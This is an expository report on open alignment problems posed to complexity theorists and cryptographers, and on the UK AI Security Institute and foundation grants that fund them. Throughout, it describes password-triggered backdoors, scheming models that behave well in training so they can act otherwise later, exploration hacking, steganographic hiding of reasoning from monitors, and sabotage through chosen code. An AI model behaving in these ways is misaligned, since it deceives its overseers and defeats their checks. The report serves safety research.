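# Open Problems That Alignment Researchers Have Posed to Complexity Theorists and Cryptographers

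## What alignment researchers ask of theorists, and the terms needed to follow it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Most alignment research is experimental, but since about 2022 some organisations in the field have turned part of the work into mathematical problems and asked theoretical computer scientists to solve them. Most of these problems belong to complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or communication a computation needs, or to cryptography, which studies what one party can hide from or prove to another when computing power is limited. The organisations posing them include the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the UK government.

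### What testing cannot rule out

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on a million prompts and gets no dangerous replies. If the prompts resemble the ones customers will send, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. (With a true rate of p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p times n is about 3.) But a rate of three in a million would still produce three thousand dangerous replies in a billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes this gap between testing and deployment and offers a partial remedy. The method estimates the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably enough with the number of queries to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume tested.

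That helps with failures that become gradually rarer. But a forecaster has nothing to extrapolate from if the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular 128-bit password. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such passwords, and a tester who tried a trillion a second for the age of the universe would get through roughly a billionth of them. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on particular trigger inputs and look normal elsewhere. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares backdoors with the possibility that an AI system would behave well in training on purpose, so that it could behave uncooperatively later. The trigger would then be any sign that the test is over. Scott Aaronson makes the same point about ordinary safety testing in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from late 2025. Any model that a reputable company releases will already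 have said in testing that its intentions are good, but nobody can tell why it said so.

### Why theorems, and why impossibility theorems

Aaronson is a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who spent two years on leave at OpenAI. He describes recent progress in alignment as "almost entirely empirical", and the fear is that methods supported only by experiments will fail when the stakes are high. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK institute, gave an example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Around 2022, a DeepMind team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and this mostly worked. The team then trained it to write poetry. It still avoided racist statements when answering factual questions, but it would readily write racist poems.

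Irving argues more broadly that nobody can yet experiment on the systems that worry him. When current models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays after a couple of turns, whereas people can sustain a debate over dozens or hundreds of points. Experiments on current models may therefore miss problems that arise in long arguments. Theorists can still describe a system that argues well in mathematical terms and ask which training methods would work on it.

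The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute wants such work to produce "asymptotic guarantees". These are proofs that a system will meet its specification if the training process gets enough of certain resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The team chose this goal because tests on current models may be too weak and full formal verification may be too hard. Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving and others founded in 2026, aims to prove theorems under assumptions about training that may not strictly hold, rather than prove such guarantees for neural networks as they really are, so it also wants experiments alongside the theorems.

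Alignment researchers also want impossibility theorems, because a proof that no protocol of some kind can work lets people stop looking for one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Information Theory and Cryptography* asks for both positive and impossibility results, on the basis that they steer effort towards tractable approaches. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, derives upper and lower bounds on the resources needed to bring AI agents and people into agreement. Nayebi looks for barriers in best-case settings first, which is sensible because a task that takes too many resources for idealised agents is unlikely to take fewer for real ones. Impossibility results also have a political use. Reed, who interviewed Irving, notes that a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down.

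Some people doubt that theory will help much. Irving says the AI companies do hardly any theory because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work, and he allows that they might be right. Aaronson raises a different doubt, which seems more serious. Theorems about checking a claim require the claim to be stated mathematically, and nobody has such a statement for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". He suggests that finding one may be 90% of the problem.

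### Efficient computation

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, or about 10,000 for 100-digit numbers. Trying every setting of n on/off switches takes 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 switches, and is not polynomial. Theorists call polynomial-time algorithms efficient. This definition has proved convenient, but it is rough because it includes algorithms that take n^50 steps.

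*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. For example, "Does any input make this neural network output 1?" is in NP because such an input is a certificate, which can be checked by running the network on it. *coNP* is the class of questions whose "no" answers have such certificates. "Does this network output 0 on every input?" is in coNP because a single input that produces 1 shows that the answer is no. Nobody knows of a short certificate that would confirm a "yes" answer for networks in general. If an output of 1 stands for a catastrophic act, the safety question is the one in coNP. Aaronson notes that deciding whether a bad input exists is also NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every question in NP. Most theorists believe this is impossible.

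Many of the problems are about *Boolean circuits* instead of neural networks. A Boolean circuit uses AND, OR and NOT gates to turn input bits into output bits, and its size is the number of gates. For example, the circuit (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) uses four gates to check whether bits a and b differ. Circuits and neural networks can simulate each other. A neuron that computes the larger of 0 and a + b − 1 acts as an AND gate, and a network whose weights have finitely many digits is in effect a very large circuit.

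An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions of one fixed type in a single step, with its workings hidden. Alignment theorists often treat human judgement as an oracle. For example, an algorithm may query a person about whether a paragraph is polite, and the theorist counts the queries without trying to model the person. Black-box access to a neural network is similar, since an analyst can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights.

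### Provers and verifiers

In an interactive proof, a powerful, untrusted *prover* argues for a claim and a limited, trusted *verifier* decides whether to accept it. Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to her, and the prover says their colours differ. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. A prover who sees two colours answers correctly every time. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of twenty correct guesses in a row is below one in a million.

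A protocol is *complete* if an honest prover can make true claims pass, and *sound* if the verifier rejects false claims with high probability whatever the prover does. The ball test has both properties, and it lets the verifier learn something she could not have checked on her own. This attracts people who work on scalable oversight, the search for ways for people or weaker AI systems to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly.

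The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that an efficient verifier who can toss coins and question a prover can check any claim that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computer would need exponential time. Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's alignment team had this theorem and related results in mind when it recruited him in 2022. The team wanted to know whether such results could show how a weak but trustworthy verifier might force a powerful AI to tell the truth. Applying the theorem to AI is difficult because the claim to be checked is hard to state, and because the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no AI system has.

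### Hard problems and hidden workings

NP-hardness is a *worst-case* notion. If a problem is NP-hard, then under the usual assumptions no efficient algorithm gets every instance right, but most instances might still be easy. *Average-case* hardness is the stronger claim that every efficient algorithm fails on a good share of instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. Whether a problem is hard in this sense depends on the distribution. For example, finding a factor of a random whole number is often trivial because half of all whole numbers are even, but much of cryptography assumes that ordinary computers cannot factor the product of two random 1,000-digit primes in any reasonable time.

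A worst-case theorem about neural networks may apply only to contrived networks, in which case we can infer little from it about the networks that training produces. But a model that hides its intentions might be one of those contrived cases.

Cryptographers need average-case hardness. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Aaronson uses an example that resembles the standard ones. For a fixed base b and a number N that is the product of two primes, the function sends x to the remainder of b^x on division by N. Repeated squaring makes this quick to compute. With b = 3, N = 35 and x = 5, we get 3² = 9, then 9² = 81, which leaves 11, then 11 × 3 = 33. Recovering 5 from 33 is easy by trial and error, but when N has hundreds of digits, inverting the function is believed to be infeasible, at least without a large quantum computer. Nobody has proved that one-way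 functions exist, and a proof would show that some problems in NP have no efficient algorithm. Cryptographic theorems are therefore usually conditional, proving that a scheme is secure if a particular problem is hard.

Two sources of data are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm can tell samples of one from samples of the other noticeably better than guessing. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. It can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so an observer with unlimited time could detect it by trying every seed, but an observer with realistic resources cannot tell its output from coin tosses. Text watermarks and undetectable backdoors both rely on differences that exist but would take too long to find.

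*Program obfuscation* means rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can read how it works. Most of the theory uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, their obfuscated forms are computationally indistinguishable. For example, if one program computes x + x and the other computes 2x, nobody can efficiently work out from the obfuscated code which was the original. Most cryptographers believe that such obfuscation is possible, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which ARC published in 2026. The post describes it as hiding everything except a program's input-output behaviour, but that is a stronger requirement, which no obfuscator can meet for every program. The post's concern still applies under the weaker definition. If somebody could obfuscate a model's weights in this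 way, standard attempts to understand the model by reading them would, in the worst case, be hopeless. ARC proposes to get around this by watching the training process and recording structure as it forms.

### Learning from examples

The last term, from learning theory, is *PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct"). A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if an efficient algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. For example, if an alarm trips above some unknown temperature, a learner given past readings, each labelled with whether the alarm tripped, can use the lowest tripped reading as the threshold. After 300 readings, the learner can be about 95% confident that this rule errs on no more than 1% of new ones. The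 arithmetic is the same as in the chatbot test, with 3/300 in place of three in a million.

It also has the same weakness, which is that the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source. Aaronson sees the whole alignment problem, from a certain perspective, as predicting what a model will do on inputs unlike those it trained on. The UK institute's alignment team also observes that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as scattered at random, while in the worst case for safety, the model controls where they fall.

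### Three kinds of request

Requests to theorists differ in what would count as an answer. A proof or refutation of a stated conjecture would completely answer some of them. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks for a proof of ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture, a formal version of the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason.

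It is harder to say when a protocol has been improved enough. The institute would like versions of debate that use less computing power and rely on weaker assumptions. In debate, AI systems argue for or against an answer before a weaker judge. Someone can always ask for a further improvement unless a lower bound shows that none is possible.

Alignment researchers also ask theorists for definitions. The institute asks what "honest" should mean in a theorem about debate, and Aaronson asks how to formalise a backdoor that a model could remove only by losing some of its own capabilities. Researchers can't prove that a definition is the right one, so they have to judge it by the theorems it leads to and by whether it still describes the original concern. ARC has built much of its recent work around "mechanistic" estimates of a network's behaviour, but acknowledged in its 2026 post that it has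 no clear definition of the word. Even a conjecture may need work on definitions before it can be properly posed. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar first had to establish for which random neural networks the no-coincidence question makes sense.

The difference between proving a conjecture and choosing a definition matters more now that AI systems prove theorems. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiment, because a machine can check a proof. That reasoning applies to a conjecture with a fixed statement but much less to a definition, and Resolution remarks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

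### Where a problem stands, and when the lists appeared

This report uses five terms for the status of each problem on 6 December 2026. A problem is *solved* if someone has published a proof or refutation of the statement as originally posed, and a computer-checked proof counts. It is *advanced* if a published result answers part of it, such as a special case, or improves a bound, or answers the whole question using an assumption that the original did not allow. It is *reframed* if a new formulation has replaced it, as shown by a text in which researchers pose the new version and pursue it instead. It is *dropped* only if those who posed it say so. Silence is not enough, because small teams go quiet for many reasons. It is *untouched* if a search found no published progress. This is the least certain status, since a single overlooked paper would overturn it. Requests for a protocol or a definition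 will seldom count as solved, because there is no statement to prove or refute.

The main lists and calls date from 2022 to 2026. ARC set out its programme on heuristic arguments in 2022 and posed a conjecture on backdoors in 2024. In 2025, ARC posed its no-coincidence conjecture, the foundation Open Philanthropy (2025) called for proposals, and the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute published its research agenda. In July 2025, Kumar (2025) published *contributing to an open problems list* on behalf of the ODYSSEY conference, and on 30 July the institute published *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Aaronson's invitation to send him problems dates from December 2025. In 2026, Resolution launched under the name Sequent and then announced a grant from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy.

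## The UK AI Security Institute's problem list for theorists

In May 2025 the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a research agenda that explains how it finds problems for theorists. On 30 July the institute opened the Alignment Project, a fund to pay researchers, including those new to alignment, to work on such problems.

### From a safety case to a problem

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, built from claims and the evidence for each. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. Nobody can yet write a complete one for a very advanced AI system, so the institute's team writes sketches. For each sketch, it takes a proposal for aligning AI, works out which claims a developer would have to defend, and marks where the argument or evidence is missing. It then tries to restate each gap as a problem in an existing field, such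 as complexity theory or game theory, and funds specialists in that field to work on it.

The team works this way because alignment research is hard to coordinate. The most useful work for one group depends on what other groups are doing, and these dependencies are difficult to see. Researchers therefore tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test and neglect others that are necessary for the whole argument. A sketch lets researchers see the neglected gaps and work on several at once.

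The team's first sketch is about using debate to train an honest AI system. It chose honesty because a deceptive system could hide information that matters for safety, whereas people could ask an honest one whether a proposed action would cause harm. An honest system could also help with the rest of alignment research without sabotaging it. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims:

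1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers, provided that the systems play it well.
3. The systems will behave in much the same way after deployment.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

One gap is in the support for claim 2, which relies on prover-estimator debate. This protocol is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, which are wrong arguments of many steps whose flaw neither debater can efficiently locate. One AI system, the prover, splits a question into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability, and the prover then chooses one to split further. The team needed a proof that an honest prover can succeed, but the proof it had in May 2025 works only if the prover can estimate probabilities accurately. Otherwise, the prover does not know which subclaim to pursue. For example, if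 the estimator gives a subclaim a probability of 0.70 when the right figure is 0.74, a prover whose estimates are off by 0.05 may miss the mistake. Real systems will be off by some amount, so a developer who cites the theorem would have to explain why this does no harm.

In the May agenda, the team asks whether anyone can reduce this accuracy requirement. The UK AI Security Institute repeats the question on the Alignment Project's computational complexity page, where it refers to a particular theorem in the proof, which was public by then. A complexity theorist can work on this question without having an opinion on safety cases or on whether debate is a good idea.

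Other gaps are harder to translate into formal problems. Claim 1 fails if a model practises exploration hacking, avoiding its best moves during training so that training never reinforces them. UK AISI's agenda suggests that ruling this out will probably take some understanding of what happens inside the network. On the complexity page, UK AISI asks for a debate protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking. Such a proof would be useful, but it would depend on a mathematical model of how a trained system withholds its best answers, and real systems might do it differently.

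### What the two pages ask for

The institute arranged the Alignment Project's research areas by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and told readers to skip to their own discipline. *AISI Alignment Project*, from the funding directory My Research Connect, lists information theory and cryptography first and complexity theory second. Each research area has a summary of the problem, a reason it matters, some reading and, in all but one case, example subproblems.

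| Heading | Subproblems | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Complexity theory** | | |
| Improving debate protocols | 10 | Can a protocol bring back counterarguments and still avoid obfuscated arguments? |
| Independence of evidence | 5 | How can we tell when pieces of evidence are really independent? |
| Prover-verifier games | 4 | Are there good protocols for training a prover? |
| Small circuits on top of heuristic functions | 3 | Which settings in AI safety fit this model? |
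| Provably correct vs provably honest | 2 | Which formal definitions of honesty would be useful? |
| Unexploitable search | 3 | How can we restrict a model's choice among equally good answers? |
| Backdoors | 5 | When is defence possible? |
| Heuristic arguments | 2 | Is the computational no-coincidence conjecture true? |
| Moonshots | 0 | Are there quite different ways to build advanced AI safely? |
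| **Information theory and cryptography** | | |
| Steganography and encoded reasoning | 4 | How much can a model hide in ordinary language? |
| Backdoors | 6 | Does further training remove them? |

That makes 44 subproblems, or 40 without the four on backdoors that appear on both pages. Half of the 34 on the complexity page come under the headings on debate protocols, independence of evidence and honesty, and nearly all of those concern prover-estimator debate. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute warns readers not to take the amount of detail as a sign of importance, because much of the variation comes from what its own staff and their collaborators have worked on so far. The launch post for The Alignment Project gives scalable oversight and debate as the example. The explanation is easy to believe, since the alignment team employed people such as Marshall, a former quantum computing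 theorist who works mainly on complexity theory and debate. The institute said it would try to bring other areas up to the same level of detail in later versions.

Several entries have little to do with debate. One of them, "Small circuits on top of heuristic functions", is about partial understanding of a network. Suppose researchers find that a model refuses a request when the user seems dangerous and the request concerns weapons, but they cannot say how the model judges either condition. They have a very small circuit, a single AND gate, on top of two functions they don't understand. The UK AI Security Institute asks which safety tools apply in this setting. It also asks whether backdoors would still be hard to detect, since most encryption needs large circuits. A backdoor made of a few gates might be too small to contain the cryptography that would hide it, although the functions underneath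 could still be large enough.

"Unexploitable search" deals with tasks that have many acceptable answers. If thousands of versions of a program would pass a company's tests, a model with a hidden aim could choose one that leaves an opening for a later attack. One possible defence is to accept only answers whose text produces a particular hash value (a short code computed from the text in a way that looks random), so that the model has much less choice. However, the institute points out that the model can choose a program first and then reword it until the hash matches. If the hash had to begin with 20 zeros in binary, this would take about a million attempts. A better method would have to restrict the features of the answer that matter while leaving the wording free, and nobody has said how to identify those features in general.

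The main new subject on the cryptography page is steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. Many plans for supervising AI depend on reading what a model writes while it reasons, and hidden messages would defeat them. The UK AI Security Institute notes that strong steganography usually needs much deeper circuits than a language model has available inside its network, so it is unclear whether a model could learn it or whether training would encourage it. A lower bound on the depth would turn this observation into a reason for confidence. The institute also asks how to use weak evidence. Investigators might occasionally get a model to translate its hidden reasoning into plain language, but many of the translations could be false alarms, and they would need a reliable way to filter these out.

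The entries differ greatly in precision. One of the precise ones concerns prover-estimator debate, where the published bound on the estimator's size has separate factors for the depth of the debate, the number of subclaims at each split, the tolerated error and the argument's stability (how little its conclusion changes when subclaims are judged with small errors). The institute asks theorists to remove one of these factors or prove that the bound is tight.

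At the other extreme, under "Moonshots", the institute asks whether there are other ways of building and deploying advanced AI that credibly reduce the risk from misaligned systems, and how hard they would be to achieve. The institute says it asks this because it is very uncertain whether existing approaches will succeed. It lists three readings but no subproblems. A good answer would matter far more than a smaller factor in the size of an estimator, but a theorist would find the estimator problem much easier to start on.

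The institute asks for a "natural" class of functions for which a defender can efficiently recognise backdoor triggers, but which a learner cannot efficiently learn from examples. Both conditions have mathematical definitions, but "natural" does not, so other researchers would have to judge whether a proposed class is natural.

### The case for recruiting theorists this way

Irving (2025) wrote *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* for users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He said that a core theme of the fund, and of an invitation-only conference in London that October, was to get more experts in complexity theory, other areas of theory and software verification to work on safety, including people who had never done so. When a reader asked "Why complexity theory?", Irving replied with links to the research agenda.

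In its May agenda, the UK AISI team mainly argues that there are now enough well-defined problems for the number of theorists in alignment to grow tenfold without anyone needing to invent more. The team says that most of these problems can be understood without a full picture of the debate safety case, and that work on one seldom has to wait for another, so newcomers could contribute with the skills they already have. However, the team acknowledges that many of the problems on its list are not yet concrete enough to work on.

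On its home page, UK AISI quotes two of the fund's advisers who argue for proofs in particular. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, thinks provable guarantees suit cases where a solution must survive "optimization pressure", as it must when a capable system is searching for ways around it. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, stresses that AI is an attractive target for attackers. These are good reasons to want guarantees but weaker reasons to expect them, and according to the agenda, the field is far from being able to base a safety case on them.

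The method also depends heavily on the sketch. If debate fails for a reason the sketch omits, theorists could solve a dozen subproblems without making developers any safer. A commenter on the agenda who did not expect debate to succeed still liked the list because many of its subproblems would be useful for other approaches, and the team agreed that this mattered. That defence applies well to the subproblems on backdoors and independence of evidence, but much less well to the one about a factor in the size of the estimator.

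The same commenter made a more basic criticism of the list, which contains theorems about particular debate ideas and attempts to formalise fuzzy notions. The commenter argued that some notions may be too big to formalise first and apply afterwards. The example was systematic human error, since every error looks systematic in a sufficiently detailed model of people. For such notions, researchers would need to study how an AI system could safely build up a concept, or how to obtain it from something that has already learned it. The team replied that it could instead assume that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions and look for protocols that detect when those errors could change the answer. This avoids a full theory of human error, but the team acknowledged that it still requires a big assumption about people.

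*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the agenda as "surprisingly theoretical / broad" and the funding as not huge.

### The money and the winners

The fund launched with just over £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Transformer, which Open Philanthropy funds, called the new money a meaningful addition but small compared with other spending.

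Backers at the launch included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Independent teams could apply, as could researchers at universities, companies and nonprofits anywhere in the world. In its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI welcomed people who were just starting to explore the subject. It offered up to £1 million per project, plus computing resources and advice from its researchers.

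UK AISI's funding call received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. The institute worked with shortlisted applicants on their plans and budgets, then outside experts and a moderation board reviewed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. The institute had originally planned to tell applicants the result in November 2025, but announced the winners on 20 February 2026.

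By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The 60 projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If all £27 million went to these projects, they received an average of £450,000 each.

How much of this went to complexity theory or cryptography is less clear. UK AISI names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the winning fields, but gives no number for each. It describes three of the projects:

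- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Part of the work is about what a system should remember or deliberately forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

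Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists two more projects. Ben Van Roy plans a general mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system. John Duchi leads a project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences. None of these five projects is in complexity theory or cryptography, although LawZero's has a kind of prover and verifier.

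The fund did support some complexity theory. *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) credits the Alignment Project in its acknowledgements. It studies doubly-efficient interactive proofs, in which the verifier does very little work and the honest prover needs only a realistic amount of computing power, unlike the prover in IP = PSPACE.

Two later papers on the theory of debate name other funders. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) acknowledges a research institute funded by the US National Science Foundation and a Coefficient Giving grant held by Aaronson. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) thanks Coefficient Giving and ARIA, among others. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, but the paper does not mention that fund. Both papers cite prover-estimator debate, so theorists are working on the central subject of the institute's list even in papers that do not credit the fund.

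### The second round

When the institute announced the winners, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer, and the government's press release said the same. By August 2026, the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute expected to run further academic grant programmes but gave no subject or date for them. An earlier and much smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund of March 2025, offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project for research on AI security (UK AISI's *Grants*).

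The website gives no reason for the change. The money may have run out, since the first round awarded more than £27 million, according to the same page, and the institute had described that figure in February as the total available.

Staff departures may also have contributed. The alignment team had run the fund, and in June 2026 Irving, Jacob Pfau, Alex Holness-Tofts and other members started Resolution. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says he left because he wanted to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and he does not connect his departure with the fund.

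The new organisation still wants theory, but it plans to get enough of it by automating research. In the launch post, under its first name of Sequent, the founders say they will invest heavily in this automation. They argue that theory makes it more effective because proofs are better than experiments at showing which directions are promising. If they are right, AI systems may take over many of the well-specified subproblems that the institute had hoped to give to newly recruited theorists.

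## Calls from foundations, other public funders and AI companies

The UK institute was unusual in addressing complexity theorists and cryptographers by name. Other funders have mostly issued calls that these researchers could answer only in part, or that suited other kinds of theorists. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021) invited work on deep learning systems, the large neural networks behind modern AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) sought only theory, and Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered 21 areas of technical research.

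| Call | Money | Deadline | What applicants sent first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Up to $750,000 per project, over up to two years | 1 December 2021 | A project description of up to ten pages |
| ARIA, 2024 | Up to £3.5 million in the first year, for 10 to 16 awards | 28 May 2024 | A full proposal |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million over five months | 15 April 2025 | A 300-word expression of interest |

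The 2021 terms come from a draft and may have changed before the call opened. ARIA also expected to spend about £1.9 million on a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026. In 2025 Open Philanthropy said it could spend well over $40 million if the applications were good enough.

### What each funder wanted from theorists

In 2021 a complexity theorist would have found little to apply for. Open Philanthropy wanted projects on forecasting risks, improving human feedback for tasks that are hard for people to judge, interpretability (explaining how a network arrives at its outputs), and making AI truthful and honest. Applicants had to explain how their project would help prevent certain failures. For example, people might reward the wrong behaviour because they can't evaluate what a system has done, which is the problem that debate is meant to solve, or a system might behave well in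 training and competently pursue something else afterwards. Open Philanthropy even invited new definitions of honesty, but wanted them to be fruitful for machine learning research.

ARIA did want theory, though mostly from theorists outside complexity theory and cryptography. It planned for people to write a mathematical model of the part of the world in which an AI system will act, along with a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. The AI system would then come with a proof certificate, an argument that a computer can check efficiently, showing that the system meets the specification in every version of the model that people consider possible. Here again, AI would act as the prover by searching for the proof, and a simple program would act as the verifier by checking it.

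Nobody had a language for writing all of this down. It would have to combine differential equations, random processes and neural networks with 100 million parameters, and let people update a proof when part of the system changed. ARIA wanted a dissertation-length definition of such a language, and hoped it would have an influence like that of Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of SQL databases. Many of the approaches it suggested come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. ARIA said it cared more about description length (how briefly one can write a system down) than about computational complexity.

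The US National Science Foundation ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes the motivation as making systems robust to unexpected situations and monitoring them for unsafe behaviour, and gives autonomous robots and clinical decisions as examples.

By 2025, Open Philanthropy's own call included research areas for theorists. Open Philanthropy put two of the 21 areas under the heading "Trust from first principles", arguing that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because they rest on validated theories, and that AI needs something similar.

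The first of these areas is white-box estimation of rare misbehaviour. Given a model, a precisely defined distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, a researcher has to estimate how often the output has that property when it is too rare to find by sampling. Even if no test run produces a terrible output, the researcher can observe how the network's internal activity varies and might be able to extrapolate to the activity that would produce one. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the 21 areas, recommends developing such methods on events common enough for brute-force sampling to give the correct frequency. It calls the area a favourite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds.

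The other area is the theoretical study of inductive biases. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to settle on some rules over others when all of them fit its training data. If somebody checked every answer during training, "follow the instructions" and "follow the instructions when somebody is checking" fit the data equally well. Open Philanthropy wanted to know which kind of rule training tends to find, and in particular how likely training is to produce scheming, where a model behaves well in order to pursue other goals later.

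Open Philanthropy suggested starting with a simple model of computation, such as Boolean circuits, and working up to a broader theory. Researchers could also study whether real training has something like a "speed prior", a preference for quick computations, which might make scheming less likely because scheming takes extra steps. Existing learning theory gives poor worst-case guarantees, while real networks often generalise well. It warned that anyone trying to close this gap must deal with the no free lunch theorem, which shows that no learner beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. An explanation of why networks work therefore has to identify something special about real data.

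In the same guide, Open Philanthropy tells applicants that it is "more sensible" to answer questions about today's language models with thorough experiments than with mathematics, wherever experiments can answer them. It accepts that experiments cannot settle questions about every possible input or output. Nobody can find a 128-bit password by experiment, for example. Open Philanthropy also expects theory to become more necessary as models improve and people have more reason to distrust their outputs. The preference for experiments excludes much less alignment theory than it seems to, because most of the safety questions that theorists have taken up are about all inputs or about a prover nobody trusts.

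Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pushed harder for experiments. Its agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), says that most research on overseeing systems more capable than their supervisors "has been theoretical", but that models are now good enough to test the ideas. The foundation wants to learn when schemes such as debate succeed or fail in practice. The agenda also includes questions for theorists. One is "Which problem classes admit efficient verification despite difficult generation?", which complexity theorists have studied since they began studying NP. Another is which worst-case limits on a stronger model's behaviour a weaker overseer could verify.

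### How they judged proposals

ARIA required applicants proposing theoretical work to define their problem with several formal criteria that they could in principle write in a proof assistant such as Lean. They had to say which of these criteria earlier work had failed to meet, compare two or three approaches, and explain why they would not have done the work without ARIA's funding. Proving three stated properties of a construction could count as success. ARIA expected some problem statements to turn out wrong or intractable, and allowed researchers to change course after discussing it with the programme director.

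Twice a year, ARIA would survey the researchers about whose results they were using. It described these measures as an attempt to approximate each person's Shapley value, a game-theory method of dividing credit within a group according to what each member adds. This suited a programme that needed a single language at the end, but it would not suit a cryptographer working alone on one hard conjecture.

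Open Philanthropy's main condition for work on inductive biases was realism. Proposals could not rely heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic scenarios, and researchers had to check that real neural networks did not commonly violate their claims. It also preferred regular experiments, first in toy models and then in language models. A theorem about debate between idealised provers would be hard to fit to these criteria, since no such provers exist to experiment on. The realism condition reasonably guards against theory that never applies to anything, but it could also exclude impossibility results, because a worst-case construction can refute a proposed guarantee even if ordinary training would never produce it.

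Backdoors were one of Open Philanthropy's favourite topics, and it set conditions that a cryptographer would recognise. The attacker could alter the model's weights in any way, so the defender could not prevent the attacker from inserting a backdoor. Open Philanthropy preferred defences that recognise a trigger at run time. It gave lower priority to removing the backdoor or reconstructing its trigger from the weights because these are so difficult. It proposed experimental work, but the UK institute asks theorists about the same task of recognising triggers.

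Funders are also limited by what they can assess. Open Philanthropy said its 21 areas were biased towards those its evaluators knew. It set a high bar for proposals on new, more transparent network architectures, partly because it might not be able to tell useful ones from misguided ones. A funder without complexity theorists on its staff would presumably have the same trouble with a proposal about interactive proofs.

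### OpenAI and Scott Aaronson

OpenAI recruited a complexity theorist, Aaronson, directly in 2022, for a planned year that became two. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he told students that he felt sheepish lecturing on AI safety as "a quantum computing person" with only five months in the subject. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, introduced him as a visiting scientist working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety.

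In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson recalls that when he joined OpenAI, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and others argued that experiments may be enough to make AI more capable, but that "we tried it and it worked" is not good enough for safety.

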